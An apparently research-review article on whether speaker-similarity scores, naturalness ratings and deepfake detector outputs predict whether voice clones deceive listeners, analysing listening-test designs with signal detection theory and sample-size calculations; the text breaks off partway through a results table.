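# Do automated similarity scores predict whether synthetic media fools people?

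## What the scores measure and what counts as being fooled

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, usually made from a short recording of them. Voice clones let people who have lost the ability to speak talk through a device in something close to their old voice (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*). Impersonators use voice clones too. In 2019, a UK energy company transferred $243,000 after someone used AI to imitate the voice of its parent company's chief executive (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*). In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters got a robocall in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary.

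Testing a new voice generator on people takes money and time, so developers and outside evaluators instead use similarity scores from speaker-verification software, ratings of how natural the speech sounds, and the output of deepfake detectors. These proxy scores stand in for a target outcome, which may be a listener's belief or action, or a loss to fraud.

If a generator's clones score 0.7 on similarity, whether that is high depends on the software that computed the score and on what real recordings of one person score in the same test. The score should not be read as a percentage mark. Even a high score is only partial evidence that the clones could deceive people, because it bears on only some of the things that "deceive" can mean.

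### How voice cloning works

Sun and colleagues describe a cloning system as having three parts. A speaker encoder turns the reference recording into a compact representation of the voice. An acoustic model combines that representation with the text to produce acoustic features, which roughly describe which frequencies sound at which moment. A vocoder then turns those features into sound. The reference recording can be very short. The standard procedure on Seed-TTS-Eval, a widely used cloning benchmark, supplies about three seconds of speech, according to the *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026).

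A related technique, voice conversion, starts from another person's speech instead of from text and changes the voice while keeping the words. Generators can also produce voices that belong to nobody. Lavan and colleagues tested 40 such voices and 40 clones. Only the clones can be judged on how well they resemble an original, because the other voices don't have one.

### What goes into each score and what comes out

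The similarity score comes from a speaker-verification model, which engineers train to decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker. The model converts a recording of any length into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. TitaNet, one such model, produces 192 of them. The similarity score, or SIM, is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, here A from a real recording of the target and B from the clone:

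SIM(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator treats the lists as arrows in space and multiplies their lengths, so that only their directions affect the score. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 24, the denominator is 5 × 5, and the score is 0.96. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 1 the most similar (*Pretraining Strategies, Waveform Model Choice, and Acoustic Configurations*, 2020). Some developers multiply the result by 100.

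Similarity scores need to be compared with the scores real speech receives. On the English part of Seed-TTS-Eval, *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), a report on a speech generator, lists 0.734 for real recordings of the same person and 0.700 for real speech passed through a vocoder, so the evaluator's 0.7 would be close to real speech there. But the comparison depends on which verification model does the scoring. In the same table, one model gives a generator called F5-TTS 0.647, well below real speech, while another gives both F5-TTS and real recordings 0.742.

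Cloned voices can even score higher than real recordings of the same speaker. In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) scored real same-speaker recordings at 70.7 out of 100 on a clean multilingual set, where one generator reached 87.6. (On their in-the-wild set, the real recordings scored higher than every generator.) A clone can't sound more like a person than the person does, so some of the score must reflect other things. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) list background noise, tonal balance and the length of the file among them. They also point out that a verification model needs only the few features that separate one speaker from another, so its score can leave out much of what makes a voice recognisable, especially rhythm.

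Raw similarity scores are hard to interpret, so many researchers report an equal error rate (EER) instead. They score pairs of real recordings and pairs of one real and one synthetic recording. The EER is the error rate at the cutoff where the model wrongly rejects real pairs as often as it wrongly accepts synthetic ones. A higher EER means the model is worse at distinguishing clones from the real speaker, with 0% being perfect separation and 50% no better than chance.

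A similarity score is also weaker evidence when the generator has been trained to raise it. Both the Qwen report and Clark and colleagues describe training that rewards the generator for higher similarity scores, and Clark and colleagues used the same verification model for the reward and the evaluation.

Naturalness ratings come from human listeners, who each hear a clip and grade it. In the test shown in *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025), listeners rated how natural, meaning how human-sounding, the recording was, from 1 ("Bad, completely unnatural speech") to 5 ("Excellent, completely natural speech"). The average of the grades is the mean opinion score, or MOS. It doesn't measure whether the clip sounds like the intended speaker. It also doesn't show whether listeners believe the speech came from a human, since a listener can give a 4 to speech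 they are quite sure came from a machine.

Many published naturalness scores are predicted MOS, a model's estimate of the grade listeners would have given. Saeki, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *UTMOS*, trained a widely used predictor on ratings that listeners gave in earlier speech-synthesis and voice-conversion competitions. Another predictor, DNSMOS, was trained on recordings that software had cleaned of noise. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how researchers evaluate speech generators, call using DNSMOS on synthetic speech a typical mismatch. Predicted scores can also be low for real speech. In Clark and colleagues' tests, a version of UTMOS gave original human recordings an average of 2.80 on one set of clips and 3.69 on another.

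Readers who see a MOS in a safety report should therefore first check whether people or software produced it. Telecommunications engineers faced this confusion long ago, and *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* (2016), a standard from the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, prescribes labels that distinguish listening-test scores from model estimates.

A detector works on a single file. In *ASVspoof 2021*, the plan for a public detection contest, Delgado, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked entrants to build a classifier that separates genuine ("bona fide") from spoofed speech and returns one score per audio file. A cutoff then turns the score into "real" or "fake". The speech literature also calls detectors countermeasures. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) distinguish stand-alone detectors from speaker verification systems designed to resist spoofing. The speaker's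 identity plays no part in a stand-alone detector's score.

Evaluators of misuse count a generator as more dangerous when its clips evade detectors. That inference holds for human victims only if people and detectors pick up the same flaws, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) note in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* that automatic detectors often miss cues that listeners catch effortlessly, such as emotional tone.

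### Four things that "fooled" can mean

The weakest claim is that the voice sounds human. *The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the human fooling rate. Listeners hear one clip at a time and must answer "human" or "machine", and the rate is the percentage of machine clips they call human. Listeners also call some real recordings machine-made, so the rate for synthetic speech means little without the rate for real speech to compare it with.

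A second claim is that the voice sounds like the named person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested the two claims in separate experiments with separate groups of listeners. One group heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both, without being warned that some voices might be artificial. The other group heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. The same-speaker rate, which is the share of "same person" answers, was about 80% when a clone was paired with its original. The second group correctly identified cloned voices as AI-generated about 60% of the time.

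A same-speaker rate from paid online participants may be a poor guide to what a family member would conclude. A stranger comparing two clips has only the clips to go on, and Carbonneau and colleagues note that people who do not know a speaker find habits such as rhythm and pronunciation hard to judge. A sister or an old colleague has heard those habits for years.

Being fooled can also mean doing what the voice asks. Erscoi and Kinnunen stress that people do not base trust on acoustic evidence alone, and that real attackers exploit the standing of a relative or an authority. People also don't always act on what they believe. Someone may be sure that the boss is on the line and still follow the rule about calling back, or may doubt the voice and comply anyway for fear of being wrong.

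The last outcome is the loss of money or data, which is what fraud statistics count. McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, reported that fraudsters had taken €95 million from the bank Fideuram through AI impersonation. The size of such a loss depends on the whole operation, including the payment controls that failed, and not only on the quality of the imitation. Fraud statistics also leave out some harms, such as the New Hampshire robocall, which was an attempt to change what voters did and could succeed without any listener losing money.

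### Fooling a machine

When a bank recognises telephone customers by voice, an impostor has to get past software that compares the caller with a stored reference and accepts the call if the match score reaches a cutoff. NIST, the US standards agency, describes two possible errors in its authentication guidelines: a false match lets an impostor in, and a false non-match turns the rightful customer away. It requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for any biometric system. That rate covers only impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone, so it gives no assurance against clones. NIST also does not allow voice to be used for biometric comparison at all.

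Independent auditors have used synthetic speech from easily available tools to get past voice logins in use at banks, according to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025).

The similarity score comes close to measuring directly whether a synthetic voice can fool a voice login, because the login makes the same sort of comparison, though with its own model and cutoff. A high SIM is therefore much stronger evidence of a risk to voice logins than of a risk that worried parents will be fooled.

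| Score | What goes in | What comes out | Outcome it most nearly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (SIM) | A real recording of the target and a clip of the clone | A cosine from −1 to 1 | A voice login accepts the clip; among people, the voice sounds like the named person |
| MOS | One clip, several listeners | An average grade from 1 to 5 | The voice sounds human |
| Predicted MOS | One clip, no listeners | An estimate of that grade | The voice sounds human, at one further remove |
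| Detector score | One clip | A real-or-fake score | An automatic filter passes the clip; among people, the voice sounds human |

No score in the table comes near to measuring whether a listener acts or whether anyone loses money.

Naturalness and similarity scores can diverge widely, as an invented case shows. An evaluator makes three test clips imitating Helen Marsh, a sixty-year-old finance director with a Scottish accent, and plays them to her assistant, who has agreed to take part. The first clip has flawless speech but sounds like a younger woman from the south of England. Strangers rate it 4.7 for naturalness and call it human, but it scores 0.31 for similarity, and the assistant knows within a few words that it isn't Helen. The second clip has Helen's pitch and timbre under a metallic buzz. It scores 0.78 for similarity and 2.6 for naturalness, and the assistant takes it for Helen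 on a bad line. The third clip does well on both scores and the assistant believes it, but he rings Helen back, as he does about every payment, and does not make the payment. An evaluator who had only the naturalness ratings might consider the first clip a serious danger, though it would not deceive anyone who had worked with Helen.

### Correlation, by clip and by system

To test whether a score tracks one of these outcomes, researchers compute a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the score and human judgment rise together perfectly, about 0 when neither helps predict the other, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The common linear version measures how closely the relationship between the two follows a straight line. Rank correlation uses only their order, so it suits a score that orders clips correctly but spaces them unevenly.

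Researchers can calculate the correlation at two levels, and the results often differ a great deal. At clip level, each recording is one data point, while at system level researchers average the values for all of a generator's clips to get one data point per generator. *MOSNet* (2019) compares some listeners' ratings with those of the whole panel, for clips from a 2018 voice-conversion contest. The correlation was 0.805 across clips and 0.994 across systems. Individual taste and chance affect the ratings of any one recording, and averaging over many recordings removes most of that effect. Because listeners disagree with each other about single clips, even a very good automated score can't be expected to match their ratings of those clips perfectly.

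Speech researchers mostly care about the system level, meaning each generator's average over many recordings. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2023* (2023) made system-level rank correlation its main measure because users of predicted ratings chiefly want to know how systems rank, and *WTMOS* (2026) describes system averages as often more stable. This suits a developer choosing between generators, but an evaluator of misuse needs scores that work on individual clips, because an impostor needs only one convincing clip. A score can rank ten generators correctly and still fail to separate a convincing clip from a botched one by the same generator. A correlation across ten generators also rests on only ten data points, even if thousands of recordings went into the averages.

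## Measuring whether listeners are fooled

Testing whether a proxy score predicts deception requires a direct measurement of deception, which for voices usually means a listening test. Listening tests have produced conflicting results. Barrington and colleagues and Lavan and colleagues both cloned voices with ElevenLabs software and played them to paid online listeners. Barrington's listeners could tell clones from real recordings moderately well, while Lavan's barely could. The difference may well have more to do with how each team prepared its clips than with the clones, so evaluators need to read a listening test's design before its result.

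### Asking who is speaking and asking whether it is real

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 speakers. In their identity test, 304 listeners judged whether two clips with different words came from the same person. In their naturalness test, a separate group of 300 judged whether a single clip was real. Each person judged 40 items, plus four checks in which the recording gave the right answer, and the researchers dropped anyone who failed a check.

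The groups are best kept apart because a listener who knows that some voices are artificial may answer "different person" whenever a clip sounds odd, and the answer then no longer measures how alike the voices sound.

The same-speaker rate of about 80% for clones needs to be compared with the rates for real recordings. The median listener said "same person" for 100% of real pairs from one speaker, 83.3% of pairs with a clone, and 11.1% of pairs from two different people. The low rate for different people suggests that the clone rate reflects more than a habit of saying "same". Clones still fell short of real recordings. About 59% of listeners said "same" for every real pair from one speaker, but only 27% did so for every pair with a clone.

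The 11.1% figure depends on which strangers the researchers paired. A young woman and an old man would be too easy to tell apart, so Barrington and colleagues used a speaker-verification model to find each speaker's closest match among the others. An evaluator testing a similarity score should choose the pairs some other way, because otherwise the score being tested determines which comparisons listeners hear.

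In the naturalness test, people correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. They therefore mistook 39.2% of the clones for real voices, which is the fooling rate. The difference between 39.2% and 67.4% shows that listeners could tell clones from real voices to some extent, but it isn't a good measure of how well.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A listener's fooling rate, the share of fakes they accept as real, depends partly on how readily they call any recording fake. Suppose one listener catches 90% of fakes but also calls 60% of real recordings fake, while another catches 60% of fakes and calls 22% of real recordings fake. The two are equally good at telling real from fake, but their fooling rates are 10% and 40% because the first is more inclined to say "fake".

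Signal detection theory measures a listener's ability to tell fakes from real clips separately from any habit of favoring one answer. It assumes that each clip gives the listener an impression of how artificial it sounds. Across real clips, these impressions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across fakes, they follow a curve of the same shape with a higher mean, called d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the listener can only guess.

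The listener says "fake" whenever the impression exceeds some cutoff k. Two percentages from the test then fix both k and d′. The hit rate H is the share of fakes that the listener calls fake, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of real clips that the listener calls fake. Write z(p) for the point on the standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The share of real clips above the cutoff is F, which gives k = −z(F). The share of fakes above it is H, which gives d′ − k = z(H). Adding the two equations removes the cutoff:

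d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias, written c, is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between the two curves:

c = k − d′/2 = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means the listener leans towards "fake", and a positive c towards "real". (Some researchers count real voices as the signal, which reverses the sign.) Both listeners above have a d′ of 1.03. For Barrington's naturalness test, d′ is about 0.73, with a slight lean towards "real".

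### Worse ears or more suspicion?

The largest listening test so far is an online game. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players on fakes from 138 generators. They compared the results with a 2021 run of the same game, in which 472 people judged fakes from 13 systems. In each round, a player listens to one clip as many times as they like, answers "real" or "fake", and then sees the correct answer.

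Between the two runs, accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have come to distrust real speech, not that they have become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

The d′ calculation supports only part of that conclusion:

2021: d′ = z(0.729) − z(0.273) = 0.61 + 0.60 = 1.21

2026: d′ = z(0.712) − z(0.359) = 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92

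Bias moved from about 0.00 to −0.10, so players became more likely to say "fake". That change alone would have raised their accuracy on fakes. With d′ still at 1.21, a cutoff that gave 64.1% on real clips would have given about 80% on fakes. Players got only 71.2%, so they had also become worse at telling real clips from fake ones. Saying "fake" more often kept this decline from showing in their accuracy on fakes.

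That could mean that the fakes had improved or that the real clips had changed. The 2026 game took its real speech from three collections, two of them published after 2021, and some genuine recordings sound more artificial than others. If the new real clips sounded a little stranger, players with the same hearing and cutoff as the 2021 players would produce figures much like these. Müller and Choong could have tested this by playing some of the 2021 clips to the 2026 players.

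The game was meant to serve real speech half of the time, but the published percentages suggest that about 65% of the judgments concerned fakes. That share is needed to reconcile the overall accuracy of 68.7% with the 64.1% reported for real clips and 71.2% for fakes. The accuracy figures for separate groups of generators imply the same share. If so, players who saw the right answer after every round could learn that "fake" was the better guess, and some of their apparent distrust was a sensible response to the mix of clips.

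The average detection rate also depends on which generators the researchers used. In both runs, the software showed a generator more often the more it fooled people. A generator that players caught 60% of the time came up about twice as often as one they caught 80% of the time. The average of 71.2% is therefore weighted towards fakes that are harder to detect. Players caught 74.9% of fakes from older kinds of system, but only 65.4% of those from commercial services and generators built like language models combined, and 61.3% of those from commercial services alone. Using the false-alarm rate from the whole game, 61.3% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.65. An evaluator of a current product should compare it with 0.65 rather than 0.92.

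Even 0.65 may flatter ordinary listeners. The players chose to take part, knew that many clips were fake and got feedback throughout. Their accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds, against 71.0% among people who had played more than 15. (Those who kept playing may also have been better from the start.)

### Real recordings as a moving baseline

Lavan and colleagues found that the same real recordings can sound more or less human depending on what people hear alongside them. They played 40 recordings of real speakers to three groups of 50 people. The first group heard them mixed with generic AI voices, which imitated nobody, and called 81% of the real recordings human. The second group heard them mixed with voice clones and called 62% human. The third group heard real, generic and cloned voices together and called 72% of the real recordings human. The researchers suggest that listeners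 second-guess themselves when the fakes are convincing.

This swing of 19 percentage points is more than twice the fall in Müller and Choong's game, so better fakes in the 2026 game could have lowered the scores for real speech even if public trust in recordings hadn't changed. It also means that evaluators can't reuse a real-speech baseline from an earlier experiment. They have to test real clips alongside the generator's output, with the same listeners.

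| Test | Synthetic clips called real | Real clips called real | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 27.1% | 72.7% | 1.21 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 28.8% | 64.1% | 0.92 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 39.2% | 67.4% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 41% | 81% | 1.30 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 58% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones with generic voices present | 70% | 72% | 0.13 |

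Lavan and colleagues calculated d′ for each listener and averaged the results. The other values in the table follow from the overall percentages.

The fooling rates in the table are a poor way to rank the tests. Lavan's clones passed as human 58% of the time in one experiment and 70% in another, even though the clips were identical and d′, which measures how well listeners tell clones from real voices, hardly changed. Listeners in the experiment with the higher rate were more willing to say "human" about everything.

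Editing probably explains part of the gap between Barrington's 0.73 and Lavan's 0.10. Lavan and colleagues wanted ideal examples of both kinds of voice, so they screened the clones for obvious faults and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both clones and real recordings. Barrington's speakers recorded themselves through a web page, and many spoke without a script. Every listener in that study correctly judged the same six clips, all of them real and five of them unscripted. Removing incidental noises from a real voice makes it harder to recognise as real, which lowers d′ even if the clones stay the same. Lavan's design is better suited to studying polished audio, such as advertisements, and Barrington's to studying recordings more like voicemails.

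### Can a clone seem more human than its source?

Studies of faces have found that people sometimes judge AI-generated portraits to be real more often than photographs. Lavan and colleagues looked for the same effect in voices and did not find it on average, although some individual clones sounded more real than their originals. By contrast, American raters in *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer* (Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found clones more human-like, warmer and more authoritative than the source recordings. The raters also said they would trust the clones more and be more comfortable having an intimate conversation with them. On the five-point scale for warmth, the sources averaged 2.4 and the clones 2.8.

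The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the speakers were different. Zhou and colleagues recorded 86 non-native English speakers in the United States, cloned their voices with three systems, and recruited 177 raters who spoke only English. The clones sounded much more like native speech than the originals did. Lavan's speakers mostly had American or southern British accents, so cloning had less of an accent to remove. Lavan's British listeners also rated British voices as more real than American ones. Zhou's raters were probably responding in part to an accent closer to their own.

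Zhou's raters also answered a different question. They graded how human-like each clip sounded, using wording that the researchers deliberately left ambiguous, and never had to decide whether the clip was real. A person can rate a foreign accent as less "human-like" without suspecting that a machine produced it.

The change of accent is a weakness for impersonation, because a clone that has lost its owner's accent may win a stranger's trust but still fail to fool the owner's brother. Greater trust in the voice is a reason to worry about scams in which the caller claims to be from a bank or a helpline, because the listener doesn't know how the caller should sound. It is much weaker evidence about calls that claim to come from a relative.

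### Below chance in a scam scenario

Most listening tests use neutral sentences. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) instead used the opening seconds of scam calls. Twenty-two people heard 16 clips, half synthetic and half recorded by human speakers from the same scripts, and labelled each "AI", "human" or "unsure". They were right 37.5% of the time. Bhatti and colleagues conclude that listeners did reliably worse than random guessing, and also report a d′ near zero.

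The two results are compatible because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. Someone who can't tell real clips from fake ones, answers "unsure" a quarter of the time and guesses on the rest will be right on half of the remaining three-quarters, which is exactly 37.5%. Chance would be 50% only if listeners had to choose "real" or "fake" for every clip, with equal numbers of each. Under those conditions, a score well below half would require some ability to separate the voices and a tendency to label them the wrong way round. Accuracy here shouldn't be compared with 50%, and the d′ near zero is the better summary.

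Even that summary rests on four voices, two synthetic and two human, all male and American. The synthetic voices were stock products, not clones. Listeners most often answered "human" for all four clips of one synthetic voice, Michael, and for two of the four clips of the other, Matt. For one of the two human speakers, "human" was not the clear favourite on any of his four recordings. His voice may simply sound artificial in this setting, and he accounts for half of the human baseline. Bhatti's statistical test also treated the 352 answers as independent, although they came from 22 people who heard the same four voices repeatedly.

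The experiment gives a reason to distrust listeners' reported confidence. Nearly half of the listeners were "very confident" about at least five clips, and "very confident" was the most common rating for several clips that most people got wrong. San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025) found in *Human perception of audio deepfakes* that people were more often right when they felt sure. Confidence can therefore be informative in some cases, but it can't replace the count of right and wrong answers.

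### Familiar voices

Almost all the listeners in these tests were strangers to the speakers, whereas a fraudster who poses as a daughter calls her parents. Parents would presumably be harder to fool, but there is little evidence for this, and most of it concerns celebrities.

San Segundo and colleagues review two earlier experiments on whether people can tell synthetic voices from real ones. In 2015, with a much older kind of synthesis, people were right about half the time, regardless of whether the voice was unknown, briefly introduced or famous. In 2021, with newer cloning software, accuracy rose to about 80% for famous voices, but a brief introduction to a voice still made no difference. In their own experiment, San Segundo and colleagues asked 28 Spanish and 26 Japanese listeners to judge 80 clips, some from interviews with celebrities. Overall accuracy was 59%. Among the Japanese listeners,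 knowing the celebrity's voice had no significant effect on accuracy.

Knowing the language mattered more consistently in that experiment. The Japanese listeners caught 65% of the fake audiobook clips in Japanese and 37% of those in Spanish, which almost none of them knew. Müller and Choong found no significant advantage for native speakers in 2026, but people who choose to play a game in English probably understand it well. The 2021 run of the game showed an advantage for native speakers, and Sun and colleagues note that older players in that run were easier to fool. The 2026 run shows no meaningful trend with age, but its age analysis stops at 49, so it leaves out the older people many would expect to be most at risk.

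The University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) announces another study of a well-known voice, in which researchers at York and Southampton will ask members of the public to compare genuine recordings of Caine with a licensed ElevenLabs replica. The August announcement gives no results. A celebrity is also a limited stand-in for a relative, since people know an actor's voice mostly from scripted performances. McVean's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime* describes plans to move from celebrity voices to those of family and friends.

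*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* tested recordings and clones of people who knew each other in pairs. Forty-seven of these people rated clips of themselves and their friends, and 47 strangers rated the same clips. The strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings on traits such as trustworthiness and competence. People who knew the voice rated the clones similarly to the recordings or lower, and they rated clones higher when they thought the likeness was good. These are ratings of character, so they don't show who would have been deceived. But they suggest that strangers' ratings can be a poor guide even to whether people who know a voice will rate its clone above or below the recording.

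The design is worth copying because a friend and a stranger judge the same clip, so any difference between their judgments must come from the listeners and not from the quality of the clone. An evaluator could keep the pairs of friends and strangers and replace the ratings with the two questions that Barrington and colleagues asked.

Knowing a voice can also make a person easier to fool, because they bring expectations to the call. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers staged scam calls that combined a cloned voice of a relative or friend with that person's caller ID, and found the combination highly persuasive. The study had 14 participants. Every call showed the familiar number, so the results can't show how much of the effect came from the voice.

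### Warned and unwarned listeners

People who answer the phone don't usually wonder whether the caller is a machine, but every real-or-fake test prompts listeners to consider it. Barrington and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less attentive in real life than in an experiment that directs all their attention to the voice, and so may be more easily fooled.

Erscoi and Kinnunen come closest to an experimental test of warning. They asked 47 people to act as moderators for an invented social media platform and mark any passage that sounded artificial. Some participants read that a hostile group was targeting the platform's users, and others read that they were evaluating a promising new technology. The framing had no overall effect on accuracy, but participants who read the favourable story spent about 22 seconds longer on each clip. Because both groups were told to listen for synthetic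 speech, the experiment compares two kinds of warned listener and does not show how unwarned listeners would respond.

Erscoi and Kinnunen also report that people detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels, but this result, too, depends on the scoring. They divided each clip into windows of a fifth of a second and counted the share that a participant had marked. Someone who correctly decided that a whole clip was fake, but marked only the two seconds that gave it away, would get a very low score. Participants rated synthetic and authentic clips differently on qualities such as how mechanical the voice sounded, which suggests that they noticed more than they marked.

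To measure belief in people who haven't been warned, the researcher instead gives them an ordinary task, such as taking down a message, and then asks an open question about the caller before mentioning AI. The question reveals the study's purpose, so each person can provide only one such judgment and the method needs many more people. Lavan and colleagues used a milder version. Their listeners rated how trustworthy and dominant the voices sounded before learning that some were artificial, so suspicion of AI was less likely to affect the ratings.

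Training seems to help only a little. In a University College London experiment described by The Decoder, 529 people caught deepfake speech 73% of the time, and practice with examples improved their accuracy by an average of 3.84%. In Bhatti's small sample, people who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes still misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips.

### Clip length and phone lines

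Short clips give listeners little evidence to judge by. Barrington's clips averaged 5.4 seconds, whereas the fake Biden robocall lasted 40 seconds. In the naturalness test, listeners were more accurate on longer clips and on unscripted ones. These two effects are hard to separate because people also tend to talk for longer when they answer an open question. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, accuracy again rose with clip length (correlation 0.245), but the researchers still couldn't say how much of the effect was due to length alone. Even so, they suggest that anyone who doubts a caller should ask open-ended questions and keep the conversation going.

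In the identity test, people were more likely to say "same person" when clips were longer, both for real pairs and for clones. A longer clip can thus help listeners notice that a voice is artificial but, in a different task, make them more willing to accept that it belongs to a particular person. An evaluator who expects misuse through half-minute voicemails should test half-minute clips and report the two judgments separately.

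The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of tests at phone quality. Barrington and colleagues played files with a sample rate of 44 kHz, which preserves nearly everything a person can hear, while a traditional phone line carries only a narrow band in the middle of that range. Poor audio can also affect real and synthetic speech differently. According to PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments*, people who listened through static correctly typed 67.5% of the words spoken by clones and 54.1% of those spoken by real people. That study measured whether listeners understood the voices, not whether they believed them. Even so, a phone-quality test should play the real recordings through the same phone channel as the clones, or the results will mix the effect of the line with the effect of the generator.

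### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose that listeners accept one generator's clips as real 59% of the time and another's 69% of the time. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, can estimate the number of judgments needed for each generator as

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, split between the two possible directions of a difference, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.59 and p₂ = 0.69, n is about 360. Halving the difference to five points would roughly quadruple n.

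The formula assumes that judgments are independent, but a suspicious person is suspicious of clip after clip. If each person judges m clips, and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The spread between listeners in Barrington's statistical models implies a ρ of roughly 0.02 for real-or-fake judgments and 0.14 for same-speaker judgments. At 40 clips each, 360 independent judgments would take nine people. With the correlations included and a separate panel for each generator, each panel needs about 640 judgments from 16 people for the real-or-fake test, and about 2,300 judgments from 58 people for the same-speaker test. These numbers fall if everyone hears both generators, because a person's general suspicion affects both results.

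With a small panel, it is also easy to mistake a failure to detect a difference for evidence that there is none. Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Human Voice in AI*, had 28 people rate the naturalness of three human speakers and their clones, and found no significant difference between the recordings and the ElevenLabs clones. There could still be a difference too small to detect with 28 people. Lavan and colleagues saw this happen in their own data. Their first and last experiments with clones gave d′ values of 0.10 and 0.13, but only the last was significantly above zero.

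Judgments also cluster by speaker, since some voices are easier to clone than others and some real people sound artificial. Adding listeners doesn't fix this. If Bhatti and colleagues had recruited 2,000 people instead of 22, they would have learned a lot about Michael and Matt but very little more about synthetic voices in general. With a fixed number of judgments, a researcher will usually learn more by spreading them over many speakers, as Barrington and colleagues did with 220, than by playing a few voices to more listeners.

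## Speaker-verification similarity: does a high score mean people hear the same person?

Listeners are more likely to hear a clone as the person it imitates when its similarity score is high. The score separates good cloning systems from poor ones well, but it is much worse at predicting how listeners will judge a single clip. People also accept high-scoring clones less often than their judgments of real voices would suggest. How well the score agrees with listeners depends on the speaker-verification model, and a model's verification accuracy, the usual basis for choosing one, is a poor predictor of that agreement.

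### Telling speakers apart and judging how alike they sound

Engineers train speaker-verification models on recordings labelled by speaker. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. In classification training, the model learns one direction in the embedding space for each training speaker. Each recording's embedding must point closer to its own speaker's direction than to any other speaker's, often by a set margin. In prototypical training, the software averages the embeddings of some of a speaker's recordings, and the embedding of another recording by that speaker must be closer to this average than to other speakers' averages.

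Neither method uses information about how alike two people sound. If the training set contains two brothers whose voices listeners find nearly identical, training still penalises the model for placing their recordings close together, so an ideal verification model would give the pair a low score.

Verification models have also become far better than people at telling whether two recordings are of the same speaker. In *VoxSim*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues had 12 people rate how similar the speakers sounded in about 41,600 pairs of real celebrity recordings. When those ratings were used to decide whether the speaker was the same, the error rate was 17.7%. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used verification model, has an error rate under 1% on recordings from the same source. Part of the gap must come from differences between voices that people don't notice, so a clone could get a low similarity score from the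 model and still sound right to a listener.

### The best case for the score

The best evidence in favour of similarity scores comes from a 2020 contest in which teams altered one person's speech to sound like someone else's. *Voice Conversion Challenge 2020* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest's 33 entries, including three baseline systems from the organisers. In the first task, the source and target speakers both spoke English. In the second, teams had to make English sentences sound like a Finnish, German or Mandarin speaker without any recording of that person speaking English.

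*Predictions of Subjective Ratings and Spoofing Assessments of Voice Conversion Challenge 2020* (Das, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2020) compared automated measures of the challenge entries with ratings from 68 native English and 206 native Japanese listeners. The listeners rated how natural each clip sounded and judged, on a four-point scale, whether it came from the same speaker as a real recording of the target.

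The researchers used five kinds of measure: error rates from a speaker-verification system, including the EER; cosine scores from the embeddings; scores from a synthetic-speech detector; naturalness estimates from two versions of MOSNet; and the number of words a speech recogniser got wrong. Here a high EER means that the conversion worked, because the verification system was poor at distinguishing converted clips from real recordings of the target.

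The table gives each measure's correlation with the listeners' average ratings, with English listeners first and Japanese second. Each contest entry is one data point, so the first task has 31 and the second has 28.

| Measure | Similarity, English targets | Similarity, foreign-language targets | Naturalness, English targets | Naturalness, foreign-language targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification EER | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.40 |
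| Share of clips accepted as the target | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.53 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
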